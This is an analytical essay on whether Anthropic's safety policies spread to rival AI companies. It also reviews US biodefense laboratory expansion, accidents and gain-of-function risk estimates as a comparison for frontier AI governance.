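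Anthropic may still have influenced Meta's decision indirectly. The Seoul text has the same structure as Anthropic's policy, so governments may have taken an idea that one company had tried and asked the rest to adopt it, as Anthropic had hoped. If so, the effect depended on officials who were willing to set a deadline, and Washington has had fewer of them since 2025. California, New York and the European Union now require frameworks from the largest developers through laws or codes attached to them, so further adoption is even weaker evidence of voluntary imitation.

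People also carry practices with them when they change jobs. Jan Leike worked on safety at DeepMind, then helped to run OpenAI's safety research, and moved to Anthropic in 2024. Karnofsky had been on OpenAI's board before he worked with METR and then rewrote Anthropic's policy. Competing labs were already sharing safety ideas four years before Anthropic existed, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly wrote the 2017 paper on training AI with human feedback.

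Similar models can also lead companies to similar measures. Anthropic activated its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that its new model would help an amateur build a weapon. In July OpenAI took a similar step for its ChatGPT agent, which it also described as a precaution taken without definitive evidence. Anthropic counts such safeguards among its successes. But OpenAI had been working towards its own threshold since 2023, and its models were reaching it at about the same time, so the two-month gap need not mean that it copied Anthropic.

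The record on outside evaluation is also mixed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Half a year later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei promised evaluators the same access as an employee. Altman responded by backing independent auditors and shared standards, as Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, and the White House Accord followed within weeks. Anthropic may well have raised the standard, but its rivals had already agreed to the principle of outside evaluation.

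Some of Anthropic's more burdensome positions have not spread. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI stopped supporting export controls on chips while Anthropic continued to. This fits Karnofsky's account of the strategy, in which rivals copy what is easy to adopt.

### Whether weaker promises spread too

The record suggests that companies copy one another's excuses as well as one another's safeguards, and that Anthropic was neither the only source of those excuses nor always the first.

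The earliest model for an exit clause came from METR, which suggested in 2023 that a company might continue scaling if others' progress was dangerous enough and it had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger. Under METR's strict conditions, the company would also have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first exit clause was also narrow, but its second, in October 2024, was much wider. In February 2025 Google DeepMind revised its framework to describe some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that whether it adopted them might depend on what others did. In April OpenAI reserved a similar right, warning that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Ten months later Anthropic made "industry-wide recommendations"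 a main part of its policy.

Conditional safety language appeared at one company after another within about 16 months, and Anthropic adopted an arrangement that DeepMind had used a year earlier. The companies may have been copying each other or reacting separately to the same competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. In either case, a rival's weaker promise gives a company a respectable reason to weaken its own, and these clauses make that reason part of the company's rules.

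Karnofsky said he hoped other companies would make changes like those in version 3.0, which he considers improvements. Williams and Freund feared that companies would copy the removal of the pause but not the regular public risk reports that Anthropic added to make up for it. They welcomed Anthropic's new promise to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, which would let the race to the top raise Anthropic's own standards too.

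### What would show that Anthropic caused a change

Evidence that Anthropic influenced a rival would be convincing if the rival had refused a burdensome safeguard, then adopted it soon after Anthropic did, with no new law, summit, accident or dangerous model to explain the change. The evidence would be stronger if the rival also copied an arbitrary detail, as DeepMind seems to have done, or if its staff mentioned Anthropic in internal messages. Rivals that compete with Anthropic for the same researchers should respond more than those that don't.

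By this standard, OpenAI's first framework is a plausible case, DeepMind's is a slightly better one, and Meta's and Microsoft's are weak ones. OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 doesn't count, because OpenAI attributed it to the Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities. Semafor suggested a commercial motive as well, because a company whose products are unreliable won't last long. OpenAI moved first on slowing down, and Anthropic followed three months later. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Altman published his own essay on limiting superintelligence within hours of Amodei's on 30 November, too close together for either essay to have much influenced the other.

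If Anthropic's example had been keeping other companies' standards high, they should have lowered them after Anthropic lowered its own in February. OpenAI instead tightened its rules in the following six months, after an accident. That is only one company over a short period, and OpenAI had already given itself permission to relax its rules. METR last updated its comparison of the companies' safety policies in December 2025, two months before version 3.0. Updating it again would show which companies have since dropped a promise to pause.

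Amodei claims that rivals change their practices after candidates turn them down, and he could supply the most direct evidence for this himself. Anthropic knows which practices changed and when the candidates gave their reasons, and the other companies know when they changed their rules. If the changes regularly came after the refusals and before any outside pressure, his account would be much harder to doubt.

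## Biodefense laboratories after 2001 and their accidents

After 2001 the United States greatly expanded its research on deadly pathogens because officials feared that terrorists would use them. Unlike the AI labs' founders, these officials were spending public money, and inspectors, auditors and journalists have monitored the laboratories ever since.

American guidelines divide laboratory work into four biosafety levels, summarised in *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Level 1 is for microbes that don't usually make healthy adults ill, and level 2 is for moderately dangerous ones. Level 3 is for pathogens that may spread through the air and kill. Level 4 is for the most dangerous pathogens, such as Ebola, for which there may be no vaccine or treatment. Laboratories at levels 3 and 4 are called high-containment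 laboratories. The right level depends on the task as well as the pathogen, so staff can do some diagnostic work on anthrax at level 2. US law separately restricts the possession of select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that could cause mass harm. Anyone who keeps one must register with the government, and staff who handle them must pass an FBI check. A level-3 laboratory that keeps no select agents doesn't have to register, which is the main reason nobody knows how many level-3 laboratories exist.

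### The building programme

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to two senators and several news organisations. Twenty-two people caught anthrax and five died. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory, but at the time the attacks seemed to show that the United States had too few such laboratories. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which funds much of the government's research on infection, said it lacked the high-containment laboratory space to develop vaccines and drugs against an attack.

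Congress responded by increasing funding for civilian biodefense from $690 million in 2001 to $5.4 billion in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories*. NIAID paid for two large level-4 laboratories, in Boston and in Galveston, Texas, and for 13 level-3 laboratories at universities from Hawaii to New Jersey. The Army began a $683 million expansion of its main biodefense institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The new Department of Homeland Security started building a laboratory next door and chose a site in Kansas for another, to study animal diseases. State public health departments also expanded, from 69 level-3 laboratories in 2001 to 139 in 2003.

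Rhodes's testimony to Congress, *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), reported that the number of level-4 laboratories had risen from 5 before the 2001 attacks to 15, including at least one still being planned. Many of the others can't have been open either, because GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) found only 7 operating in June 2009. Another 7 were at some stage between planning and final checks. One of those was to replace an existing laboratory, so the total would eventually reach 13.

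The growth at level 3 was much larger and harder to count. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which regulates select agents that infect people, had 415 level-3 laboratories on its register in 2004 and 1,362 in 2008. University laboratories accounted for the largest share of the increase, rising from 120 to 474. But the number of organisations that owned level-3 laboratories rose only from 150 to 242. An organisation could count either a single room or a whole suite as one laboratory, so some of the growth may come from differences in how organisations filled in the form. The 2004 figure may also be too low because registration had only just become compulsory. Even so, most of the increase was almost certainly real, because construction money surged.

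### Nobody responsible for the total

GAO thought it understandable that the expansion began without a plan in an emergency, but was more troubled that there was still no plan more than seven years later. Each agency had estimated the laboratory space it needed for its own work and, over several budgets, built what Congress would fund. No one had compared the total with what the country needed, or asked how many such laboratories it could run safely.

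All 12 federal agencies that GAO asked said they were not responsible for tracking the country's high-containment laboratories and did not know how many there were. Some intelligence officials said they would need a complete list to trace the source of another attack. Earlier attempts to make one had failed. A NIAID survey found 277 level-3 laboratories, but few organisations replied. Two departments later estimated 630 laboratories at levels 3 and 4 combined, less than half the number of level-3 laboratories alone on the CDC's register in 2008.

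Fear of terrorism prompted the construction of high-containment laboratories, but other motives helped to keep it going. The Congressional Research Service noted that universities built them to compete for the new grants and to recruit staff. These laboratories cost a lot to run even when half empty, and the Service warned that agencies might ask for larger research budgets to justify the expense. An agency that had built too much would then have a reason to expand its dangerous research beyond what it had planned.

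Registered organisations had to assess the risks of their own laboratories, but no agency had to assess the combined risk. In 2007 Rhodes told Congress that new laboratories would be riskier because their staff had less experience. In 2009 GAO was more cautious and wrote that nobody knew how the risks of new and established laboratories compared. It also found that no agency was studying whether the total risk grew in proportion to the number of laboratories, or faster or slower.

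Inspection did not keep pace with the growth in laboratories. Between 2004 and 2008 the budget of the CDC's select agent office fell from $14.2 million to $12.1 million, while its inspectors increased from 25 to 28. The number of registered level-3 laboratories per inspector rose from about 17 to about 49. Government investigators found that 11 of the 15 universities they visited, and all eight of the state, local and private laboratories they examined, failed to comply fully with the select agent rules.

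In Britain, by contrast, a new high-containment laboratory had to notify a single national regulator, and in many cases get its permission, before starting work. GAO recommended in 2009 that the president's national security adviser put one body in charge of evaluating the whole American system. Much of the oversight still depends on which pathogens a laboratory keeps and who pays for its research. In August 2026 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed a partial remedy. *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend NIH's biosafety rules, which now cover only research with engineered genetic material, to all biological hazards, while cutting paperwork for low-risk work.

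### How many laboratories there are now

Fewer US organisations work with select agents now than at the end of the boom. In early 2009 there were 386, with about 15,300 approved staff. At the end of 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, counted 230, with 8,902 approved staff. Of those 230 organisations, 181 had approval for level-3 work and eight for level 4. The smaller number of organisations could still own as many laboratories as before, and the figures exclude level-3 laboratories without select agents.

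GAO reports that 19 countries and Taiwan now operate level-4 laboratories and four more countries are planning or building one. King's College London's *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens not matched by biosafety and biosecurity* (2023) reports 69 laboratories operating, under construction or planned, up from 59 two years earlier. Most of the new construction was in Asia. About three quarters of the working laboratories were in cities, according to the college's *Global BioLabs Report 2023*.

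The number of level 3 laboratories is known only roughly. Zoppè (2022), in *High-level biocontainment laboratories*, repeats an estimate, now several years old, of more than 3,000 in 86 countries. CSET's *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications* searched scientific papers for signs of such laboratories because nobody keeps a full list.

### Texas A&M's unreported infections

In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial infection that causes recurring fever, after helping to clean equipment in a level-3 laboratory. She was ill for weeks before doctors identified the disease. The university waited a year to tell the CDC, although the law required it to do so immediately. Blood tests in 2006 also suggested that three of its workers had come into contact with the bacterium that causes Q fever, and the university did not report those results.

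The infections became public because the Sunshine Project, a tiny watchdog group in Austin, requested Texas A&M's files under the state's open-records law. In 2007 the CDC suspended all of the university's research on select agents. Its inspectors found that people without security clearance had been able to access the pathogens. The university paid a fine of $1 million, about half of the total the health department had collected for select agent violations by April 2009.

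No federal inspector had discovered the case, and the university would probably have escaped punishment if nobody had asked for its records. Rhodes also found that people disagreed about what counted as an exposure, so a laboratory could persuade itself that it did not have to report a worker who had antibodies but felt well.

GAO examined three other incidents alongside this one. The first was the alleged misuse of anthrax from Fort Detrick. Seven months after the anthrax letters, an Army inspection found that the bacteria had escaped from a secure suite there into unprotected parts of the building, and that the laboratory had not properly reported earlier exposures. Another was the loss of power at the CDC's high-containment laboratories in Atlanta in 2007 and 2008. During the first power cut, the backup generators also failed at a new level-4 building that had not yet opened.

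The fourth incident did the most visible damage. In the summer of 2007 foot-and-mouth virus, which is harmless to people but ruinous for farmers, escaped from a research site at Pirbright in southern England and infected cattle on nearby farms. Investigators blamed leaking drains. The organisations that shared the site had known the pipes were old but had disagreed about who should pay to repair them.

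### Three discoveries in 2014

Some of the most embarrassing American incidents happened at the agencies that set the safety rules. In June 2014 a CDC laboratory in Atlanta sent anthrax samples to colleagues in less secure laboratories, wrongly believing that the bacteria were dead. The scientists had no approved written plan and had not checked that their procedure reliably killed the bacteria. About a week later an employee noticed bacteria growing in material left over from the experiment. The CDC offered antibiotics and vaccination to around 80 employees who might have been exposed. Nobody fell ill, but the CDC closed the laboratory and its head resigned.

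While reviewing that accident, the CDC's leaders learned of another. Months earlier, the agency's influenza laboratory had accidentally contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with a deadly one and sent the mixture to a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Georgia. Scientists there became suspicious when their chickens died, and told the CDC's influenza staff in May. The news took about six weeks to reach senior managers. A later review found that a scientist in a hurry had taken shortcuts. No one caught the virus. In July the CDC's director, Tom Frieden, stopped all shipments of biological material from the agency's high-containment laboratories until each laboratory had passed a review.

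On 1 July, staff preparing to move a Food and Drug Administration laboratory near Washington found six old vials labelled as smallpox in a cold-storage room. International agreement allows only two laboratories to keep the virus, one in Atlanta and the other in Russia. Tests showed that two of the vials, which had apparently been there since the 1950s, still held live virus. The vials had not leaked, and the government later destroyed them. There were no records of the vials, so inspectors could not have detected the problem by checking records.

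Late in 2014, monkeys at Tulane University's primate centre in Louisiana, the site of one of the 13 new regional laboratories, fell ill with a dangerous bacterium. The monkeys had not been used in any experiment, but scientists elsewhere on the site were studying the bacterium. Investigators suspected that staff had carried it out of the laboratory on their clothes. The government halted Tulane's select agent research in February 2015.

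### Live anthrax from Dugway

In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland told the CDC that anthrax it had received from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, was alive. Dugway was supposed to kill the bacteria before shipping them to laboratories that develop detectors and other defences. Investigators found that it had been sending out live samples for more than ten years.

The samples had gone, directly or through intermediaries, to nearly 200 laboratories across all 50 states and in several other countries. About 30 people took antibiotics as a precaution, including personnel at an American air base in South Korea, and none developed anthrax. The Pentagon's review found that military laboratories had no common standard for killing the bacteria or checking that they were dead. More than half of the batches still in storage at Dugway contained live anthrax. The Army suspended work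 with dangerous pathogens at its laboratories, and a later investigation held managers at Dugway partly responsible for a culture of complacency.

Dugway's error was similar to the CDC's a year earlier. The CDC published a detailed account of its mistake in July 2014, but Dugway went on shipping anthrax for another ten months, even though both organisations worked under the same select agent rules. This suggests that safety practices may not spread through a field just because people can read about each other's accidents.

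### Fort Detrick and the cases since

In July 2019 the CDC ordered the Army's institute at Fort Detrick to stop all research on select agents. A flood the year before had ruined the plant that sterilised its wastewater, and the institute had switched to a new system that inspectors found inadequate. They also found that some staff had not kept up their training and others had not followed safety procedures. The Army said no pathogen had escaped and nobody had fallen ill. The institute resumed some work in November and the rest the following spring.

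Inspectors stopped the work before anyone was hurt, which is what the oversight system was designed to do. It is less reassuring that they had to intervene at the country's oldest and best-known biodefense laboratory.

In April 2025 the government also shut down the National Institutes of Health's laboratory at Fort Detrick, which GAO had listed among unfinished level-4 projects in 2009. According to press reports, one worker had poked a hole in a colleague's protective suit. Officials blamed problems among contract staff that had damaged the laboratory's safety culture. If the reports are right, better engineering would not have prevented the incident, because the worker was authorized to be in the laboratory.

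Laboratories can also create a risk when they get rid of equipment. CIDRAP's *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to ‘severe bioterrorism threat’* describes a GAO investigation of the 1,316 items that two federal departments sold between 2022 and 2025. The departments did not tell the agency that handled the sales that nine of the items were subject to export controls. GAO's investigators used false identities to obtain four items that experts considered a biosecurity risk. The departments took care to decontaminate what they sold but did not assess who might buy it.

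The most recent case may not have been an accident. In October 2026 a young woman who worked at a plague research institute in Irkutsk, Siberia, died of severe pneumonia. Russian officials said she did not have plague and denied any incident at the institute. But Young (2026) points out in *Russia's plague lab mystery* that more than three weeks later they had still not said what killed her, or why the authorities had reportedly isolated or monitored about 200 of her contacts. The large response is a reason for suspicion, but it would also make sense as a precaution while doctors waited for test results. Without those results, nobody can responsibly count the death as a laboratory accident or rule that out.

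### What the official reports count

American organisations must report any theft, loss or release of a select agent. A loss means that they cannot account for the agent. A release means that a worker was exposed or that a pathogen got past the first barrier around it, such as a safety cabinet. A needle prick, a bite from an infected animal or a spill inside a locked room can therefore count as a release. Very few releases let a pathogen escape into the outside world.

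The Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of theft in 2024. Most of the losses resulted from poor record-keeping. Only 83 of the release reports came from registered organisations. The other 190 came from unregistered places such as hospital laboratories, where staff may handle a patient's sample on an open bench before anyone knows that it contains a select agent. Of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment, 876 worked at unregistered places, and none of the 945 fell ill. Dividing all 273 reports by the number of biodefense laboratories would therefore greatly exaggerate how often those laboratories have accidents.

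The reports also leave out some infections linked to laboratories. In 2009 a geneticist at the University of Chicago died of plague he caught in the laboratory, from a weakened strain that the select agent rules did not cover. In 2012 a young researcher in San Francisco died of a laboratory infection with a meningitis bacterium that was never on the select agent list. Because the rules covered neither, the programme can accurately state that no laboratory worker has died because of regulated work with select agents since it began in 2003. It also states that such work has caused no outbreak of animal disease, so it evidently does not count the infections in the Tulane monkeys as an outbreak.

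Problems are reported when somebody notices them, which can be long after they began. Dugway's live anthrax went unreported for a decade, then produced a burst of reports in 2015. During that decade, the official record made the Army's laboratories look safer than they were. Experts told GAO that many incidents probably go unreported because nobody falls ill.

Trends are therefore hard to interpret. The official report for 2018, quoted by the conservative group Judicial Watch, listed 193 releases, of which 66 came from registered organisations. By 2024, releases from registered organisations had risen by about a quarter, to 83, although the number of these organisations was generally falling. Laboratories may have become more careless, or they may have had the same number of accidents in both years but reported only four fifths of them in 2018 and all of them in 2024. The difference is also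 small enough to be chance. In other periods the number of laboratories is the obvious explanation, since tripling the number of equally careful laboratories should roughly triple the number of accidents.

The years of fastest growth are the hardest to study. The programme published its first annual report in 2016, covering 2015, according to CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016). By then the number of registered organisations had started to fall. Later figures will also be hard to compare, because in January 2025 the government removed the main *Brucella* bacteria, which cause brucellosis, from the list of select agents. Organisations had registered these agents with the CDC more often than any others, so the number of reports may now fall even if no laboratory becomes safer.

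### Incidents per laboratory-year

A fairer comparison divides the number of incidents by laboratory-years, meaning the number of laboratories multiplied by the years they operated. For 2024, the best numerator is the 83 reports from registered organisations. The denominator is much less certain, because the annual report gives the number of organisations approved for level-3 work, 181, but not the number of laboratories they own. In 2008 the average was about 5.6 per organisation. If that was still true in 2024, there were about 1,014 laboratories, and the rate was

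83 ÷ 1,014 ≈ 0.08 reports per laboratory-year,

or one report from each laboratory every 12 years. Other guesses about the average give quite different answers:

| Level-3 laboratories per organisation | Total laboratories | Reports per laboratory-year | Years between reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 543 | 0.15 | 6.5 |
| 5.6 | 1,014 | 0.08 | 12 |
| 10 | 1,810 | 0.05 | 22 |

The numerator is also uncertain, because some of the 83 releases may have happened in laboratories at other levels. The programme judged that 42 of the year's releases carried little or no risk of exposing anyone, and its breakdown suggests that these all happened at registered organisations. Leaving them out would halve the rate, but counting unreported accidents would raise it. The evidence seems to support a rate between 0.02 and 0.2.

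At a rough rate of 0.08 reports per laboratory-year, the 415 laboratories registered in 2004 would have produced about 33 reports a year, and the 1,362 registered in 2008 about 109. To keep the yearly number of accidents from rising, the accident rate per laboratory would have had to fall by about 70% in four years, while the number of inspectors hardly changed.

The rate is of very little use in estimating the risk of the accident people fear most, in which a pathogen escapes and spreads among the public. The programme reports that regulated work with select agents has not made any member of the public ill since 2003. But if the chance of such a case had been 13% every year, there would still have been about a one-in-twenty chance of no cases in the 22 years to 2024. If the chance is 1% a year, the average wait for the first case is a century, so two decades without a case are not enough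 to tell a risk of 1% from one a hundred times smaller.

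## Whether biodefense research lowered total risk

Accidents in biodefense laboratories have killed very few people since 2001, while natural epidemics have killed millions. Biodefense research could therefore have made people safer despite every accident on record, if it produced a vaccine or drug that worked in one large outbreak. It would have increased total risk if it also armed an attacker or started a pandemic.

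### The anthrax letters

Bruce Ivins worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years at the Army's institute at Fort Detrick. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that he alone mailed the 2001 anthrax letters. Investigators traced the spores to a flask that Ivins had created in 1997 and maintained. Just before each mailing, he worked alone late at night in the laboratory where he kept the flask. He had not made a habit of working those hours before, never did so again and could not explain why he had. He also used to drive long distances to mail packages under false names. Investigators say they ruled out everyone else with access to the flask's contents, including staff at two other laboratories that had received samples.

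The suggested motive was professional as well as personal. Scientists were criticising the anthrax vaccine, and Ivins feared that the Army would end his programme. The Department of Justice notes that the programme was "suddenly rejuvenated" after the attacks.

The case against Ivins never went to trial because he took his own life in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek charges. The FBI had earlier investigated Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had also worked at Fort Detrick, but concluded that he could not have had access to the flask.

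The FBI asked the National Academies to review its science, and the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found the link to the flask weaker than prosecutors had claimed. The genetic results fitted the FBI's account but did not prove it, since some of the same mutations could have arisen separately in another batch. If the mailed spores did descend from the flask, someone had grown at least one new batch from its contents. The reviewers could not tell whether this took two days or several months, which makes Ivins's late nights harder to interpret. They did not examine the police work and took no view on his guilt. The FBI replied that it had never relied on the science alone.

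The circumstantial case against Ivins is fairly strong but unproven. The origin of the anthrax is much less doubtful. The reviewers agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain, which scientists had isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and sent to Fort Detrick. The Army's institute and others then shared it with laboratories around the world. Nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of the strain. So even if Ivins was innocent, the killer almost certainly used bacteria descended from a stock that the Army kept for defensive research.

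### If the FBI was right

If Ivins was responsible, the anthrax attack came from inside biodefense. It persuaded Congress to multiply biodefense spending, and the government built many more laboratories where people could handle similar material. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2009 that high-containment laboratories could supply an attacker with pathogens or training. The outside threat may still have been real. The reviewers saw limited information about an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme. Tests there had found inconsistent traces of Ames DNA but no living anthrax.

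The danger from insiders grows with the number of people who have access, however good the buildings are. If one approved worker in 100,000 misused a pathogen each year, the 15,300 people approved in early 2009 would carry out an attack about every six and a half years, and the 8,902 approved at the end of 2024 would carry out one about every eleven. The rate is invented and probably too high, since no similar attack is known to have happened after 2001.

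Tighter rules after the letters removed some opportunities for misuse, because about 200 organisations gave away or destroyed their select agents rather than register them. But background checks have limits. Ivins had been writing emails about his worsening mental health since before the attacks, yet he still had an office at the institute when investigators searched it in November 2007, five years after Congress had tightened the rules.

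### Vaccines, drugs and tests

Money spent because of fears of bioterrorism helped develop several products that doctors later used against natural disease. Canadian government scientists designed an Ebola vaccine in the early 2000s, and researchers at Fort Detrick helped test it in monkeys. It had little commercial value, and nobody took it through large human trials until the West African epidemic that began in late 2013. In a 2015 trial in Guinea, there were no Ebola cases ten or more days after vaccination among people who received the vaccine immediately, while cases continued among those who had to wait for it. Health workers gave it to about 300,000 people in a later outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In that outbreak, about a third of the patients who received either of two new antibody treatments died, compared with half of those who received an older one. American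 biodefense agencies had helped fund both new treatments.

The United States also paid for a safer smallpox vaccine in case terrorists obtained the virus. In 2022 it used more than a million doses against mpox, a related disease. But in a Congolese trial, the smallpox drug tecovirimat healed mpox sores no faster than a placebo.

Testing capacity was clearly valuable during the anthrax attacks, when a national network of laboratories tested more than 120,000 samples for anthrax between October and December 2001. When covid-19 arrived, researchers needed level-3 laboratories to grow the virus, and some of those built after 2001 were ready. But capacity did not guarantee a quick response. In February 2020, many state laboratories could not begin testing because the CDC had sent them faulty kits.

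Work on pathogens that already exist in nature has probably prevented more deaths than it has caused so far. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, and known laboratory infections have killed a few more. The Ebola vaccine probably prevented far more deaths than that in a single outbreak. Companies had little reason to develop it, so it might have arrived years later without money from frightened governments. But a few programmes produced most of these benefits, so the benefits don't show that the United States needed more than 1,300 registered level-3 laboratories.

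### Making pathogens more dangerous in order to prepare for them

Some scientists give pathogens new abilities to learn which natural changes to watch for. When this could make a pathogen more harmful to people, officials call it gain-of-function research of concern. This research is the most disputed part of preparing for epidemics.

The public argument began in 2011, when scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. The natural virus rarely infected people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that flu researchers voluntarily stopped this work and resumed it in January 2013. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson objected that the researchers had started and ended the halt themselves, without the agreement of governments or funders. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research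 on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* describes his objection and lists the criteria that American health officials adopted for funding such work, including that no safer method could answer the same question.

In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories that summer, the White House paused funding for some research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) reports that NIAID sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered. The government ended the pause in 2017 by adopting a framework under which the health department would review the riskiest proposals before funding them. No other department set up such a review. In 2019 journalists found that the health department had approved new experiments without telling the public,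 according to *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*. GAO later found that the framework didn't make clear how officials reached their decisions.

Covid-19 made the dispute much more bitter. In December 2024 the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded that a laboratory or research accident had probably caused the pandemic, while the Democratic minority thought a natural origin also remained plausible. Neither report settled the question, but if research meant to prevent pandemics did cause this one, the harm far outweighed all the known benefits of biodefense.

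In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they had a new policy. The United States Government (2026) issued that policy on 20 July 2026. It bars federal funding for research likely to produce any of seven dangerous results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, if the consequences for society could be serious. A single independent body will review borderline proposals. Previously, the agencies that wanted to fund the work had mostly judged its risks themselves. The policy does not yet ban such research when it is privately funded. According to a 2023 estimate, the private sector carried out a quarter of American research on human pathogens.

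Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to tell institutions how to apply the policy. A Harvard Medical School list, which includes notices from that week, shows no such guidance from NIH. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page states that the research the agency flagged in 2025 remains paused. The Chinese site Huxiu reports that the pause covers 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

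The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) thinks the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for years for stricter controls, is also uneasy. He says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that agencies could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive."

### One pandemic in a century, or never

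Lipsitch has also produced some of the best-known estimates of the danger. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argued that even a moderate-sized research programme would put many lives at risk. They used the infection rate recorded in American level-3 laboratories working with select agents, about two per 1,000 laboratory-years. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18% chance of infecting at least one worker.

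Later that year Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a public health expert, estimated how many deaths this work might cause. They assumed that an infected worker would start a pandemic between 5% and 60% of the time, which gives roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work. They multiplied this by the number of people a new flu might kill, allowing for strains that killed 1% to 60% of those infected, and got an expected toll of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

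Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the bird flu projects announced in 2011, replied that the average record of other laboratories was a poor guide to his. His staff had special training, equipment and vaccinations, and would go into quarantine after an exposure. He multiplied the effects of these precautions and concluded that his work would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. That calculation is reliable only if the precautions fail independently, but a single mistake can defeat several of them. Protective clothing would not have prevented the CDC's bird flu mix-up in 2014.

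NIH paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific for an independent assessment. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in this kind of American research would cause a pandemic. If ten laboratories did the work, Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures would imply 0.1% to 1% per year, so their lowest estimate would match Gryphon's highest. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* then doubles Gryphon's figures to include deliberate misuse and multiplies them by four, assuming that three quarters of the research happens abroad. That gives a worldwide risk of 0.016% to 0.8% per year, or one pandemic every 125 to 6,250 years.

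Gryphon also estimated that an escaped natural flu strain could kill between 4 million and 80 million people. Combining the extremes gives an expected 80 to 80,000 deaths a year from American accidents. Better records would narrow this range, but laboratories report accidents to different agencies under different rules, and nobody collects all the reports. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande 2017), written by two of Gryphon's staff after the assessment, calls for basic research on how laboratory accidents happen.

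The benefits are at least as uncertain. Supporters say viruses will keep changing anyway, and knowing which changes are dangerous helps officials decide which vaccines to stockpile. A vaccine that arrived a few weeks earlier in a severe pandemic might save enough lives to justify even a large risk. But GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found no broad agreement on how far this research had directly led to any vaccine or treatment. Its literature search found only 11 relevant publications, seven of them commentaries, so there is little evidence on either side.

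Lipsitch and his co-authors don't think a benefit justifies gain-of-function research if safer work could provide it. *Gain-of-Function Research* explains that they compare dangerous experiments with what the same effort could achieve by other means, such as developing vaccines that protect against many strains of flu. By that standard the case for the research looks weak, because its supporters have to show both that it helps and that nothing safer would help as much.

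### How far the comparison with AI labs goes

Frontier AI resembles gain-of-function research more than it resembles the rest of biodefense. Most biodefense laboratories study pathogens that already exist in nature, whereas a frontier lab creates something new and then studies how dangerous it is. Lipsitch's standard therefore applies to AI labs too. Anthropic's supporters say that researchers need the most powerful models to make AI safe, but they would also have to show what researchers learned from those models that they could not have learned from weaker ones. The security flaws that defenders found with Claude are a promising example, if an older model would have missed them.

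Public alarm brings money to both biodefense and AI. In biodefense, that money paid for the Ebola vaccine but also for useless laboratory space. Experts whose budgets or share prices rise with public fear have a reason to emphasise the threat and present their own work as the answer, even if they are sincere and the threat is real.

No one controls the total risk in either field. As of December 2025, the US government had still not created the single body that GAO recommended in 2009, although it had acted on 49 of the 58 recommendations GAO had made about pathogen research in the past decade. AI companies likewise assess their own models, and no authority decides how many companies can safely build them.

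Biodefense is a poor guide to whether one AI company makes another hurry. Universities compete for grants and staff, but they don't win customers by developing deadlier pathogens. Researchers do still imitate one another. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) describes how 22 virologists announced plans to extend the bird flu work to another strain when no international rules governed such projects. But few people outside a small group of virologists were likely to make these viruses, whereas several rich companies could build large language models. The replacement argument is therefore stronger for AI than for gain-of-function research.

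The low death toll from biodefense accidents is also little reassurance about AI. Most of the pathogens involved spread poorly between people, so an accident usually stays local, but thieves could copy a stolen AI model anywhere within hours. Estimates of the risk from engineered flu are a better comparison, and experts disagreed enormously about those even with years of laboratory records.

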